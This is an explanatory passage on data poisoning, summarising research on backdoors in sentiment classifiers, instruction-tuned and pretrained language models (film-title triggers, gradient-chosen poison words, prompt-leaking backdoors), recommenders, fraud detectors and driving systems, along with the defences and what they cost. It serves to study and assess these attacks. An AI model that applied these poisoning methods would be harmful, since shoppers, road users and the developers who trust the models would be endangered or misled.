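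Adding 3% poisoned data, or 750 reviews, raised the classifier's error rate on test reviews from 12% to 23%, despite a filter that discarded outliers. The filter was better than any real one could be, because it used the true average of each class from before the poisoning. When Steinhardt and colleagues attacked two image datasets protected by the same kind of filter, the error rate never rose above 4%, even with 30% poisoned data.

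They attribute the difference to the vocabulary. The film reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of which have nothing to do with whether the writer liked the film, and the average positive review is not very different from the average negative one. An attacker therefore has many ways to build harmful examples that don't look like outliers. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) compares several datasets and reaches a similar conclusion. The IMDB classes are poorly separated, and poison can affect this dataset more than any of the others.

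The experiment favored the attacker in other ways. He knew the learning method and the entire clean training set. His poisoned reviews were word counts that did not have to form sentences, so anyone who read one would probably have noticed something wrong. But copying real reviews and giving them the opposite label did not work against the filter, which suggests that a careless attacker would fail.

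It's also not obvious who would want a classifier that misreads reviews of everything. A rival aggregator might, but a kettle manufacturer gains little from it. The manufacturer wants the classifier to misread reviews of its own kettle and work well otherwise, so that nobody investigates.

### A film title as the trigger

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, tested that kind of attack on RoBERTa, a pretrained neural language model. They trained it further on 67,439 examples from a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, and tried to make it classify any text that mentioned "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive. Unlike the glasses in the face-recognition experiments, this trigger is a phrase that innocent people often write, so the attacker never has to touch the reviews that the model later misclassifies.

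The simple version of the attack added 50 negative sentences about the film, labeled "positive". To test it, the researchers took 100 negative sentences and replaced what each was about with the film's title. The poisoned model classified all 100 as positive. It did the same with two other phrases, one of which was "this talentless actor". Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8% to 94.7%.

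A suspicious company could find those 50 sentences by searching for the title, so Wallace and colleagues also made poisoned sentences that don't contain it. They started with the same mislabelled sentences and replaced words one at a time until no part of the title was left. With 50 of these sentences, the attack success rate was 49%.

The choice of replacement words relies on gradients. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. The attacker simulates one step of training on the poisoned sentence, which is a cheap approximation to the two-level problem described in the previous section. He then calculates how the loss on his goal would change if the numbers for one word in the sentence changed slightly. This gives a gradient $g$ for that position. He can't change the numbers freely, because only real words have embeddings, so he scores each word in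 the vocabulary by

$$e\cdot g$$

where $e$ is the word's embedding. The lower the score, the more the swap should help him. With two numbers per word and $g=(2,-1)$, a word at $(1,1)$ scores 1 and a word at $(-1,2)$ scores −4, so the second is the better choice. The scores are only estimates, so the researchers took the 50 best candidates for each position, measured the loss with each one in place, and kept the best.

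The finished poison sentences are mostly ungrammatical. The attacker didn't know the victim model's parameters. The researchers designed the poison against several models with different random starting parameters, then tested it on newly trained models. But all the models had the same architecture, and Wallace and colleagues say a real attacker would need some knowledge of the victim's dataset.

It isn't entirely clear why the concealed version works. The researchers concluded that the obvious explanation, a feature collision between the garbled sentences and those that name the film, can't be the only reason. They found that before poisoning, many of the poisoned sentences were further from the test sentences in the model's feature space than ordinary training examples were.

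The poison rate depends on what counts as an example. Fifty poisoned samples are 0.07% of the 67,439 training examples, but most of those examples are fragments cut from about 6,900 full sentences. Measured against the full sentences, the rate is about 0.7%. That higher figure is probably more relevant to an aggregator whose training set consists of whole reviews.

*A Compound Data Poisoning Technique with Significant Adversarial Effects* reports a result of the same order for similar models. The attack combined flipped labels with a short piece of inserted text, and succeeded about 90% of the time with 0.5% of the training set poisoned.

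### When one model does many jobs

A company can now sort reviews by asking a general language model instead of training a classifier. Such a model learned to follow instructions by training on examples of many different tasks, and members of the public contribute some of those examples. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) asked whether poisoning the examples for a few tasks would also affect how the model handles others.

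Researchers trained models on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, half for classifying sentiment and half for detecting abusive language. They put a total of 100 poisoned samples, about 2% of the data, into five of the datasets. Each sample was a negative text that mentioned "James Bond" but was labeled positive. They then tested the models on 13 datasets not used in training, including product and food reviews. A model with three billion parameters misclassified 92.8% of the negative texts that mentioned James Bond.

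Correct labels weakened the attack but didn't stop it. It still reached 55.6% with 100 poisoned samples, 71.6% with 200, and 77.6% with 400.

Wan and colleagues explain the gap with a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word. If a review has the label "positive", contains the trigger $x$ times and currently has a score of $s$ (above zero for positive), then training on it pushes up the trigger's weight in proportion to

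$$\frac{x}{1+e^{s}}$$

A complaint with a score of −3 and a false label gives a push of 0.95 for each mention of the name. A rave with a score of +3 gives only 0.05, because the classifier already rates it as positive and training on it changes little. The most effective correctly labelled poison is therefore grudging praise that repeats the name, which a model is likely to misclassify as criticism. The researchers searched existing datasets for such texts and used another language model to score them.

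An attacker who only targets reviews and can choose the labels may not need that search. In a separate comparison using 100 mislabelled samples, randomly chosen samples succeeded 83.8% of the time on new sentiment datasets, against 69.2% for samples picked by score. The samples picked by score were better at spreading the poison to abuse detection, where they succeeded 70.7% of the time, against 37.7% for random ones.

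Larger models were easier to poison in this way. The three-billion-parameter model had more than twice the error rate of one with 770 million. Wan and colleagues found this alarming. But when they tried a broader attack, meant to make the model fail at any task when the trigger appeared, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, lost less accuracy than the smallest. Although these models are now old, the basic attack still works. In 2026, Wu and colleagues used poisoned tweets to turn a newer model against a whole topic, though their poison rate was 10%. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for methods of detecting poisoned language models, includes an attack in which a trigger makes the model strongly negative about one named person only.

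### What the defences cost

Both teams tried to protect their models. The table gives the results for two attacks. The attack that concealed the film title succeeded about half the time with 50 samples, and the one that spread mislabelled samples across many tasks succeeded 92.8% of the time with 100.

| Defence | Attack | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training early | Film title | A moderate reduction in success, measured on samples that do contain the title | Some accuracy |
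| Stop after two passes through the data instead of ten | Many tasks | Success falls to 21.4% | Accuracy 4.5% lower |
| Train in smaller steps | Many tasks | Success falls to 29.9% | Accuracy 8.0% lower |
| Remove the examples with the highest loss and retrain | Many tasks | Half the poison goes, and success falls to 35.2% | 6.3% of the data and 3.0% of accuracy |
| Inspect the least fluent sentences first | Film title | Finds 18 of 50 samples | Someone must read 622 sentences |
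| Inspect the sentences closest to the misread ones | Film title | Finds 42 of 50 samples | Someone must read 1,555 sentences and already know the trigger |

Stopping training early works because models learn the poison later than they learn the task. The poisoned samples contradict most of the other examples, so a model needs more passes through the data to fit them. A company that doesn't know about an attack can still use this defence, but it can't measure how well the defence is working, so it has no good way to decide when to stop.

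The fluency check uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Reading 622 of the 6,970 full sentences turned up 18 poisoned samples, compared with about four expected if the sentences had been chosen at random. But film critics also write odd sentences, and many unpoisoned sentences ranked above the poisoned ones. The check would presumably do even worse against poisoned reviews that were correctly labelled and written in normal English.

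Comparing the training sentences with the ones the model misread found most of the poison after someone had read 22% of the training sentences, but this can start only once the company notices that the model is misreading reviews of a particular film. Removing high-loss examples also depends on timing. Wan and colleagues measured the loss after two passes through the data. After six passes, the model had learned the poisoned examples, so their loss was low too, and catching half of them would have meant throwing away 53.2% of the training set.

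### Could the aggregator remove fake reviews first?

If the aggregator could recognise fake reviews, it could drop them before training, but reading them no longer seems to be enough to identify them. Meng and colleagues showed participants a mixture of real product reviews and reviews written by language models, and the participants told them apart 50.8% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. Participants were too suspicious of positive reviews and especially likely to believe fake negative ones. The language models tested in 2025 did no better, and tended to accept most reviews as real.

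A classifier trained to find fakes may do better. Meng and colleagues cite earlier work in which one succeeded where people struggled, although other studies found that such detectors can fail on text from an unfamiliar language model. But a detector also learns from labeled data, and if people can't tell which reviews are fake, their labels will contain many mistakes. If the aggregator counts user reports as labels, a manufacturer can also report honest complaints about his kettle as fake. None of the experiments above attacked a detector, so we don't know how well such an attack would work.

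Large platforms therefore look at more than the text. Amazon told Fortune (2023) that its models examine links between accounts, sign-in activity and review history. According to figures collected by Digital Commerce 360 (2026), Amazon blocked or removed more than 275 million fake reviews in 2024, and Google 240 million reviews that broke its rules. These figures don't measure how many reviews the companies missed or whether those end up in training data. An aggregator that copies reviews from other sites has less evidence for spotting fakes, because it usually gets the text and the stars without the account records.

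### Poisoned ratings and unpaid orders

Many shops also train recommenders, which suggest products to each customer. A common method, collaborative filtering, uses a table of who bought, clicked on or rated what, and recommends things that people with similar histories liked. In a shilling attack, an attacker opens accounts, gives them histories similar to those of the customers he wants to reach, and uses them to buy or praise his product.

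Such attacks used to need a lot of accounts, typically more than 1% of a site's users. On a site with a million customers that would be over 10,000 accounts. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, found a way to manage with 0.05%, or 500 accounts. Suppose the attacker wants to sell an obscure book to people who read thrillers. He picks another book that is easier to recommend to them, and his fake accounts show interest in both. The recommender learns to suggest the easier book to thriller readers and also learns that people who like it tend to like the obscure one. (Mao and colleagues call the easier book a "trigger item", but it is more of a stepping stone, because no input has to contain it later.)

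In a test on public data about Amazon books, with fake accounts at 0.1% of users, the promoted book reached the top 20 recommendations of 1.14% of users. With fake accounts at 0.05%, it reached the top 20 of 0.38% of users, or about four in a thousand. The nearest comparable attack reached no user's top 20 at either level. The effect is small, although four users in a thousand might be worth paying for on a very large site. The attacker had part of the training data, and the researchers did not test whether the fake accounts could get past a platform's bot and fraud defences.

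Newer recommenders use language models to read product descriptions and reviews, which gives attackers more text to manipulate. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) found that altering a product's text alone did little, and that adding fake accounts with generic behaviour helped somewhat but not reliably. The combination worked best on all three datasets when the attacker used a substitute model to design the accounts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025), a language model writes reviews to accompany the fake ratings, because the poor quality of earlier fake reviews had made such attacks weaker and easier to notice. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that language models can also imitate shoppers' behaviour, and that older defences, which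 look for known attack patterns, often miss the resulting attacks.

An attacker can also poison a shop's fraud detector. Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* describes an experiment with models that predict whether a customer will pay for an order. Each order is labelled according to whether the customer pays, so an attacker controls the labels on his own orders. He can change a label from "fraudulent" to "legitimate" by paying late. To get chosen fraudulent orders accepted, the attacker needed 12 poisoned orders against a support vector machine and 21 against a simpler linear model. With 100 poisoned orders, he could reduce the linear model's overall accuracy from 91.5% to 56%, close to a coin toss, and the support vector machine's from 95% to 81.5%.

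The researchers made up the small dataset and don't give its size, so readers can't convert these counts into a poison rate. The support vector machine, the more flexible of the two models, needed fewer poisoned orders to accept the chosen orders, which fits the earlier argument about flexible models.

### What happens on real platforms

All the attacks on sentiment classifiers above took place on researchers' own computers. *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks*, a 2017 study, tested related attacks on the live recommenders of YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. The attacks created fake visits to pairs of items, so that the site would suggest one to people looking at the other. This comes close to live poisoning, but it corrupts a record of which items people visit together, so we can infer little from it about how a model would read text.

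Gu, Cao and Fang found in *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms* (2026) that manipulated reviews in Apple's App Store raised an app's sales ranking within a week, even when the reviews were negative. Fake one-star reviews posted to hurt a competitor could therefore help it. But a ranking can rise because shoppers react to the reviews, without any model having learned from them.

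The closest case to the aggregator is Amazon's automatic review summaries. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) describes how Amazon makes them. One model picks out the keywords that reviews mention most often, such as "battery life". Another judges the sentiment about each keyword, using only the reviews that mention it, and a small language model turns the results into a paragraph. Zhai and Ching found that fake reviews are longer, more positive and more alike than honest ones. This makes them more likely to mention the common keywords, so they have more influence on the summary than on the average star rating, where every review counts equally.

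They couldn't see directly which reviews were fake, so they compared products more likely to have fake reviews with products sold by Amazon itself, which were less likely to have them. After the summaries appeared, the sales ranks of the products sold by Amazon fell by around 10% relative to others, while the ranks of products more likely to have fake reviews rose by around 20%. The differences in the summaries disappeared among expensive products, for which fake reviews cost more to buy. This supports the explanation, though it can't rule out every other difference between the groups.

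The fake reviews bias these summaries by changing what the model reads, not what it has learned, so Amazon could remove the bias by deleting the reviews and generating new summaries. If an aggregator later used the biased summaries or their sentiment scores as training labels, its model would learn the bias and keep it even after the reviews were deleted.

Even without an attacker, summaries are unreliable enough to hide some poisoning. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that language models changed the sentiment of the reviews they summarised in 26.5% of cases. If a summary of the kettle's reviews is too favourable, the aggregator cannot easily tell whether poisoning is the cause.

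No public study seems to show that false reviews entered a platform's training data and changed how its classifier scored honest ones. An outsider would have to post false reviews on a real site, wait for the platform to retrain its classifier, and then find out how the classifier scored particular complaints, which platforms rarely disclose. The experiment would also mislead real shoppers. A platform could run it safely on a private copy of its reviews, with its usual filters on, and measure how many of the 50 kettle reviews got past them.

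## How could a driving system be poisoned?

A driving system has to recognise signs and other road users, find the lanes, predict where everything nearby will move, and plan a path. In a modular system, separate models do these jobs and each passes its results to the next. An end-to-end system uses one model to turn sensor data into steering and speed. Some newer designs add a vision-language model, which takes camera images as input and answers questions in words, such as what the car should do next.

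These jobs need different training data. A sign detector learns from pictures in which someone has drawn a box around each sign and labeled it with its type. A lane detector learns from pictures in which the lane boundaries have been traced. A model that predicts movement needs fewer handmade labels, because the rest of the recording shows where each car went. An end-to-end model can learn from recordings of what drivers saw and how they steered.

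### Who could reach the data?

Car makers collect recordings with their own vehicles. An outsider would have to break in to change the files, but he can change what the vehicles record. *MIRAGE* (Parsons and Li, 2026) describes an attacker who puts an object on cars in places where data-collection vehicles regularly drive. He doesn't control the label, and he can't be sure that anyone will train on the recording. The survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) mentions another route, intercepting the data during collection. It lists data theft as a separate attack, with routes such as phishing and insiders.

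Many developers send their recordings to outside companies for labelling. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) note in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* that Scale AI labelled data for two public driving datasets, nuScenes and PandaSet. The makers of another, BDD100K, used Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Nobody has reported poison in any of these datasets, but a dishonest labeller would have had access to them. Parsons and Li consider false labels unrealistic, because developers review labels from outside and companies that label their own data control the process tightly. How easy it is to insert false labels probably depends on the developer.

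An attacker could also publish an altered copy of a public dataset, or a poisoned pretrained model for others to build on. Some developers now use generative models to make artificial driving scenes, and *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) warns that a poisoned generator would poison every model trained on its output. Lazrag and Gonzalez-Manzano (2026) tested a similar case in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks*, using a generative model to enlarge a poisoned set of laser-sensor data. The poison spread to the new examples and affected the classifiers trained on them.

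### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every picture from a stationary camera and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. This was evasion rather than poisoning, because the classifier had been trained on clean data and the researchers changed only the sign.

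They needed full access to the classifier to work out the stickers. A computer searched for a pattern that would cause the error from many distances and angles, in colours that a printer could reproduce. With $x$ for a picture of a stop sign and $\theta$ for the model's fixed parameters, it looked for a change $\delta$ such that

$$f_{\theta}(x+\delta)=\text{speed limit}$$

Someone who plants a backdoor can pick the mark $m$ first. He then looks for poison $P$ that changes the parameters so that, for almost any stop sign,

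$$f_{\theta^*(P)}(x+m)=\text{speed limit}$$

The mark can therefore be as plain as a yellow square, which an unpoisoned model would mostly ignore. Cleaning the sign removes the immediate danger in both cases, but a poisoned model will misread the next stop sign that somebody marks.

The sticker experiment also made the attack easier by giving the classifier pictures already cropped to the sign. A car needs a detector to find the sign in the whole scene. Detectors resisted these stickers at first, according to *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), though Eykholt and colleagues say they later extended their attack to a detector.

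### BadNets

The best-known poisoning experiment on road signs, in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), attacked a detector. *BadNets* considers a customer who pays somebody else to train a model or downloads a finished one. The attacker trains the model, so he controls all the data and the training settings. The customer checks only that the model is accurate on his own test pictures.

The researchers used 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs, which the detector had to sort into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They tried three marks, each about the size of a sticky note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. To make the poisoned samples, they pasted a mark onto pictures of stop signs and changed the label to "speed limit". The table compares an unpoisoned model with the three poisoned ones.

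| | Honest model | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all unmarked signs | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy on unmarked speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Marked stop signs read as speed limits | – | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, as is usual with backdoors, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 4 to 12 percentage points. A customer who tested each type of sign separately might have become suspicious, at least of the bomb model.

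In another version, the mark made the model give a random wrong answer. Its accuracy on marked signs was 1.3%, compared with 82% for an unpoisoned model on the same signs. For a physical test, the researchers stuck a yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The poisoned model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The test used only one photograph and no car.

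The researchers also found that the backdoor survived retraining, but in a much weaker form. In their test, a customer downloads the backdoored US model, keeps the early layers that extract features, and retrains the later ones on unmarked pictures of Swedish signs. The resulting model was 74.9% accurate on unmarked Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a model built from a clean US one. On marked signs, its accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the clean version.

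The attacker could strengthen the backdoor before publishing the US model by amplifying the few neurons that responded to the mark, which is model poisoning rather than data poisoning. Amplifying them by a factor of 20 cut accuracy on marked Swedish signs to 45.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on unmarked signs to 68.3%.

### Two traffic cones

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) assumed a weaker attacker, such as a dishonest labelling company, who can alter a few training pictures but cannot control the training. Their trigger was two traffic cones in an arrangement they could not find in common driving datasets. They added the cones to between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 training pictures (0.6% to 2.8%) and redrew the lane to lead the wrong way.

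A lane detector outputs lines, so the researchers couldn't just count wrong labels. They measured the angle

$$\alpha=\arccos\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

where $u$ is an arrow from the car to the true end of the lane and $v$ an arrow to the end that the model predicts. On pictures with the cones, four honest models of different designs were off by 1 to 3 degrees on average. With 20 poisoned pictures in the training set, the error was 16 to 25 degrees, and with 100 it was 21 to 25 degrees, so five times as much poison added little. On pictures without cones, the poisoned models did as well as the honest ones. (The angle seems to be measured in the camera picture, so it isn't the angle by which a car would turn.)

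Anyone who looked at these pictures could see that the lane was wrong. The second version of the attack hides this by exploiting the way programs shrink pictures before training. If a program shrinks a picture by keeping every fourth pixel in each direction, it uses only one pixel in 16. An attacker who changes just those pixels can make the small picture completely different while the large one looks almost the same. Common shrinking methods blend neighbouring pixels, but many have a similar weakness.

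A labeller sees a right-hand bend with no cones and correctly traces it. After shrinking, the picture shows a left-hand bend with cones, still labelled as turning right. Models trained on such pictures were off by 21 to 35 degrees when cones were present. The attacker has to know the shrinking method, but most of the 21 open-source lane detectors the researchers checked used one of two types of method, and the attacker could prepare poisoned pictures for each.

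Han and colleagues then tried the attack on two real vehicles, a development car running Baidu's Apollo driving software and a small unmanned vehicle. In one run, the small vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn and hit the trees beside the road. The researchers showed individual examples like this but gave no success rate over repeated drives.

A pair of cones looks different as the distance and light change, so Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, used a trigger with no fixed shape. Mud on the road or the camera lens can activate the backdoor. Their attack succeeded about 25% more often on average than the attacks they compared it with. Because mud is common, it could also activate the backdoor by accident, which would be dangerous but might expose the backdoor early. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy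 and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, used an image generator to make triggers that blend into the scene.

### A red balloon

In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) assumed that a car company gets its vision-language model from a dishonest supplier. They took 3,000 front-camera pictures from nuScenes and used an image-editing model to add an object, such as a balloon or a football. They used a language model to rewrite the correct driving advice for each picture to recommend sudden braking or acceleration. The researchers then trained the vision-language model on these 3,000 poisoned samples and the 3,000 originals with their normal answers.

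Half of this training data is poisoned, far more than in the lane attack, but the supplier doesn't have to hide it from anyone. Without the unedited originals in the training data, the model recommended the dangerous action for nearly every picture.

When the trigger was a balloon, one of the two models attacked recommended sudden acceleration in 89.5% of edited test pictures. On 100 real photographs of people holding balloons, the rate was 92%. Success rates were lower for other objects, down to 58% for a fire hydrant.

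The same model also recommended sudden acceleration for 1.1% of ordinary pictures. If a car queried it every ten seconds, it would get that answer about once every 15 minutes, and test drivers would surely notice. The researchers tested only the model's written answers, without a car or simulator, so the results don't show what a vehicle's other software would do with such advice. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an attack on a model built specifically for driving questions, with graffiti and text in another language as triggers, but it too measures the model's answers.

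### Laser sensors

A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Detectors trained on these clouds draw boxes around cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Backdoors in these detectors have often failed outdoors because the strength of a reflection depends on the material. A shiny surface reflects the pulse back only at the right angle, while a rough one scatters it in many directions.

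In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) built a trigger from a rough, highly reflective coating and simulated how it would look to a lidar. The simulation averaged over possible angles, since the attacker can't know the angle in advance, and adjusted the trigger's size for distance. The attacker adds the simulated trigger to a small part of a public dataset and alters the labels. A detector trained on that data then misses a car carrying the real coating, or draws too small a box around it. The attack succeeded 93.5% of the time on data recorded outdoors, and it also worked on models that combine lidar with a camera.

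In MIRAGE, the newest of these lidar attacks, Parsons and Li added a cluster of 250 points to some of the cars in KITTI, a public dataset, and left their correct "car" labels unchanged. They had first optimized the cluster's shape to look as much like part of a car as possible to a substitute detector with a different design from the victim's. The victim's detector learned to treat the cluster as a sign of a car, and then mistook pedestrians and cyclists for cars when they carried it. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the attack worked 73% of the time on PointPillars, a widely used detector. In some scenes the detector missed the person entirely or reported cars that weren't there.

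If this worked on a real road, the attacker would not need access to anyone's computers. But Parsons and Li added the points by computer, and they say a physical test is still to come. Poisoning enough scenes would also be hard for an outsider. At a rate of 0.5%, a collection of a million scenes would need 5,000 poisoned ones, although one parked car could appear in many scans as the recording vehicle drives past. A driving system that misclassifies a pedestrian as a car might predict the person's movements badly, but it still detects an obstacle to brake for, which it wouldn't if it missed the person entirely.

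### Other cars as the trigger

A car also has to predict where other vehicles will go. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023) claims to present the first backdoor attack on this task, and *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023) sorts the triggers into types. A driver can set off such a backdoor by driving in a certain way, without putting anything on the road.

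Chen and colleagues used this idea against end-to-end driving models in a simulator called MetaDrive. The models had learned by offline reinforcement learning, that is, from recorded drives with a score, or reward, for each action. One trigger was two cars passing the victim car at the same time. In 10% of the recordings, the attacker made the trigger appear, replaced the correct action with a sudden left turn and changed the reward.

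The table gives the share of 100 drives in which the car failed to reach its destination. The ranges cover three different triggers.

| Route | Honest model | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | 0% | 90–100% |
| Medium | 23% | 15–34% | 73–100% |
| Hard | 18% | 21–33% | 56–100% |

At first, the poisoned models also reacted to the wrong events, such as a single car passing. The researchers reduced this by adding an equal number of recordings that showed almost the right trigger followed by normal driving. On the medium and hard routes, failures when the trigger was almost right fell from 78–100% to around 10%. Smoothing the recorded paths before training reduced failures when the backdoor made the car brake, but not when it made the car turn left.

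This experiment let the poisoned model drive, so its mistakes could build up as they would on a road. But the simulator gave the model a tidy description of nearby vehicles instead of raw sensor data. The attacker also had more access than a labeler in the Scale AI example would have, since someone hired to draw boxes around cars could not normally change the steering commands or the rewards.

### A rider who disappears

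Some recent driving systems contain a world model, which predicts the next moments of a video from the previous ones. A separate action model uses the prediction to plan the car's path. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) poisoned a world model so that it would predict an empty road when a delivery rider was coming towards the car.

The researchers used eight-frame training clips from nuScenes, in which the model sees the first four frames and learns to predict the last four. They added an oncoming rider in yellow to the first four frames and left the last four unchanged, showing a clear road. The model therefore learned that this rider vanishes. No label was false and the action model trained only on clean data, so to detect the poisoning, an inspector would have to notice that the rider disappears halfway through a clip.

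| Share of clips poisoned | Rider missing from the whole prediction | Car drives on when it should yield | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

The stated poisoning rates seem to count the validation clips in the total. As a share of the 28,130 training clips alone, the 5% rate is closer to 6%. On ordinary clips, the poisoned models produced slightly more realistic videos and planned slightly more accurate paths than the unpoisoned model.

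The backdoor was not very selective. The full failure still occurred 24.6% of the time with a rider in blue and 31.4% of the time with a yellow bicycle. Both rates were about double or more the unpoisoned model's rate with the yellow rider. Tests with ordinary cyclists might therefore have revealed a problem. Even the unpoisoned model failed one time in eight, which is too often for use on the road. Shuai and colleagues tested one system on recorded clips and did not measure collisions. In a real drive, the model would make new predictions as the rider came closer, and a single correct one might be enough to make the car brake.

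### How serious is the risk?

A wrong decision by a car can kill someone before anybody can correct it, and every car with the same poisoned software has the same backdoor. But somebody has to put the trigger in front of each victim, and a person who can place objects on a road has simpler ways to cause a crash. Poisoning would mainly suit an attacker who wants the crash to look like a software fault or wants to be able to strike many cars of one make.

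The experiments differ widely in what they demand of the attacker and in how close they come to real driving.

| Experiment | What the attacker controls | Closest it came to real driving |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, road signs | All of the training | One photograph of a real sign |
| Han and colleagues, lanes | Some pictures, and in one version their labels | Demonstrations with two real vehicles |
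| Ni and colleagues, driving advice | The whole model | Photographs of real objects |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues, lidar | Some point clouds and their labels | Outdoor recordings of a real trigger |
| Chen and colleagues, end-to-end driving | Recorded drives, actions and rewards | Driving in a simulator |
| Shuai and colleagues, world model | Some video clips | Planned paths on recorded clips |
| Parsons and Li, lidar | Some scenes, but no labels | Existing recordings edited by computer |

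Only the lane attack made a real vehicle go the wrong way, and that vehicle relied on a camera. Most commercial driving systems have other sources of information besides cameras. IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017) recommended combining several sensors with a map of known sign locations. A car can use the map to anticipate a stop sign, and lidar can detect a pedestrian the camera has missed. Lidar is less useful for reading speed limits because it mainly measures shape and distance.

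Extra sensors help most when separate models process their data and the car compares the results. If one model learns from all the sensors together, poisoned data can train it to rely on the wrong sensor. Parsons and Li describe an earlier attack, BadFusion, that targets a detector using both camera and lidar data but puts its trigger only in the camera images.

Car makers' control over their own data is probably a better protection. An outsider doesn't know which recordings a maker will choose, how it will process them or when it will retrain. Smaller developers who rely on public datasets and downloaded models are easier to attack, and most published attacks involve similar conditions. Car makers seldom reveal how much outside data they use, so public information doesn't show how many cars on the road are exposed.

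Investigators do not seem to have publicly traced any crash or recall to poisoned training data. Ni and colleagues mention the pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in 2018 to show what is at stake, but that was an operational failure, not an attack. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no poisoning has happened, because it would be hard to detect. If a car ignored a stop sign with a note stuck to it, an investigator would have to suspect that the note mattered, and would need the training data, or at least the model, to tell a backdoor from an ordinary mistake.

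Road-vehicle security rules cover training data only indirectly. UN Regulation No. 155, which the EU and Japan among others apply, requires makers to manage cyber risks over a vehicle's whole life, including risks from suppliers. Its list of threats includes dishonest staff and attacks on the maker's servers, either of which could lead to poisoning, but it doesn't specifically require makers to check their training data. The EU's AI Act names data poisoning and requires providers of high-risk systems to guard against it. However, most of the Act does not apply directly to vehicles, which have their own approval rules. The European Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI.

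## How much poison does a large language model need?

Developers train language models on ever larger collections of text, and it isn't obvious whether this protects them from poisoning. If an attacker has to control a fixed percentage of the text, he must poison more of it as the collection grows, and the largest models are the safest. If he needs only a fixed number of documents, a larger collection doesn't protect the model and gives him more places to put them. The calculation for the kettle reviews suggested a fixed number, but it was for a very simple model, a classifier that counts words, and may not hold for a large language model.

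A common rule for using computing power efficiently is to train on about 20 tokens for each parameter. By that rule, a model with 600 million parameters would train on 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters would train on 260 billion. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of those tokens, they would need 12 million poisoned tokens for the small model and 260 million for the large one.

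### One token in a thousand

The figure of 0.1% comes from Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, drawing 0.1% of the tokens from poisoned documents. They then used clean data to turn the models into chatbots, first training them to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then to favour the better of two answers.

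Three of the four attacks used a trigger. One made the model write gibberish, one made it repeat the confidential text in its prompt, and one was meant to make it comply with harmful requests. The fourth needed no trigger and made the model favor one product over another, or state a falsehood as fact, for any user.

After the clean training, the gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts. The false beliefs, product preferences and prompt leaking also survived. The backdoor for harmful requests failed because the models had never learned to answer such requests coherently, not because the clean training had removed it.

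Zhang and colleagues then reduced the amount of poison in the gibberish attack. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% still had a clear effect. Every model, whatever its size, trained on 100 billion tokens, so a rate of 0.001% was always a million tokens. The results therefore can't show whether the attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned tokens or on their number.

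They considered 0.1% realistic because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the collection they used. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, which would have corrupted about 0.27% of the whole collection. In the newer Dolma 3 collection, where Wikipedia is a far smaller part, the same attack would reach about 0.004%. If the attack's strength depended on the percentage of poisoned data, the growth of web data would have made it much weaker.

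### The same 250 documents

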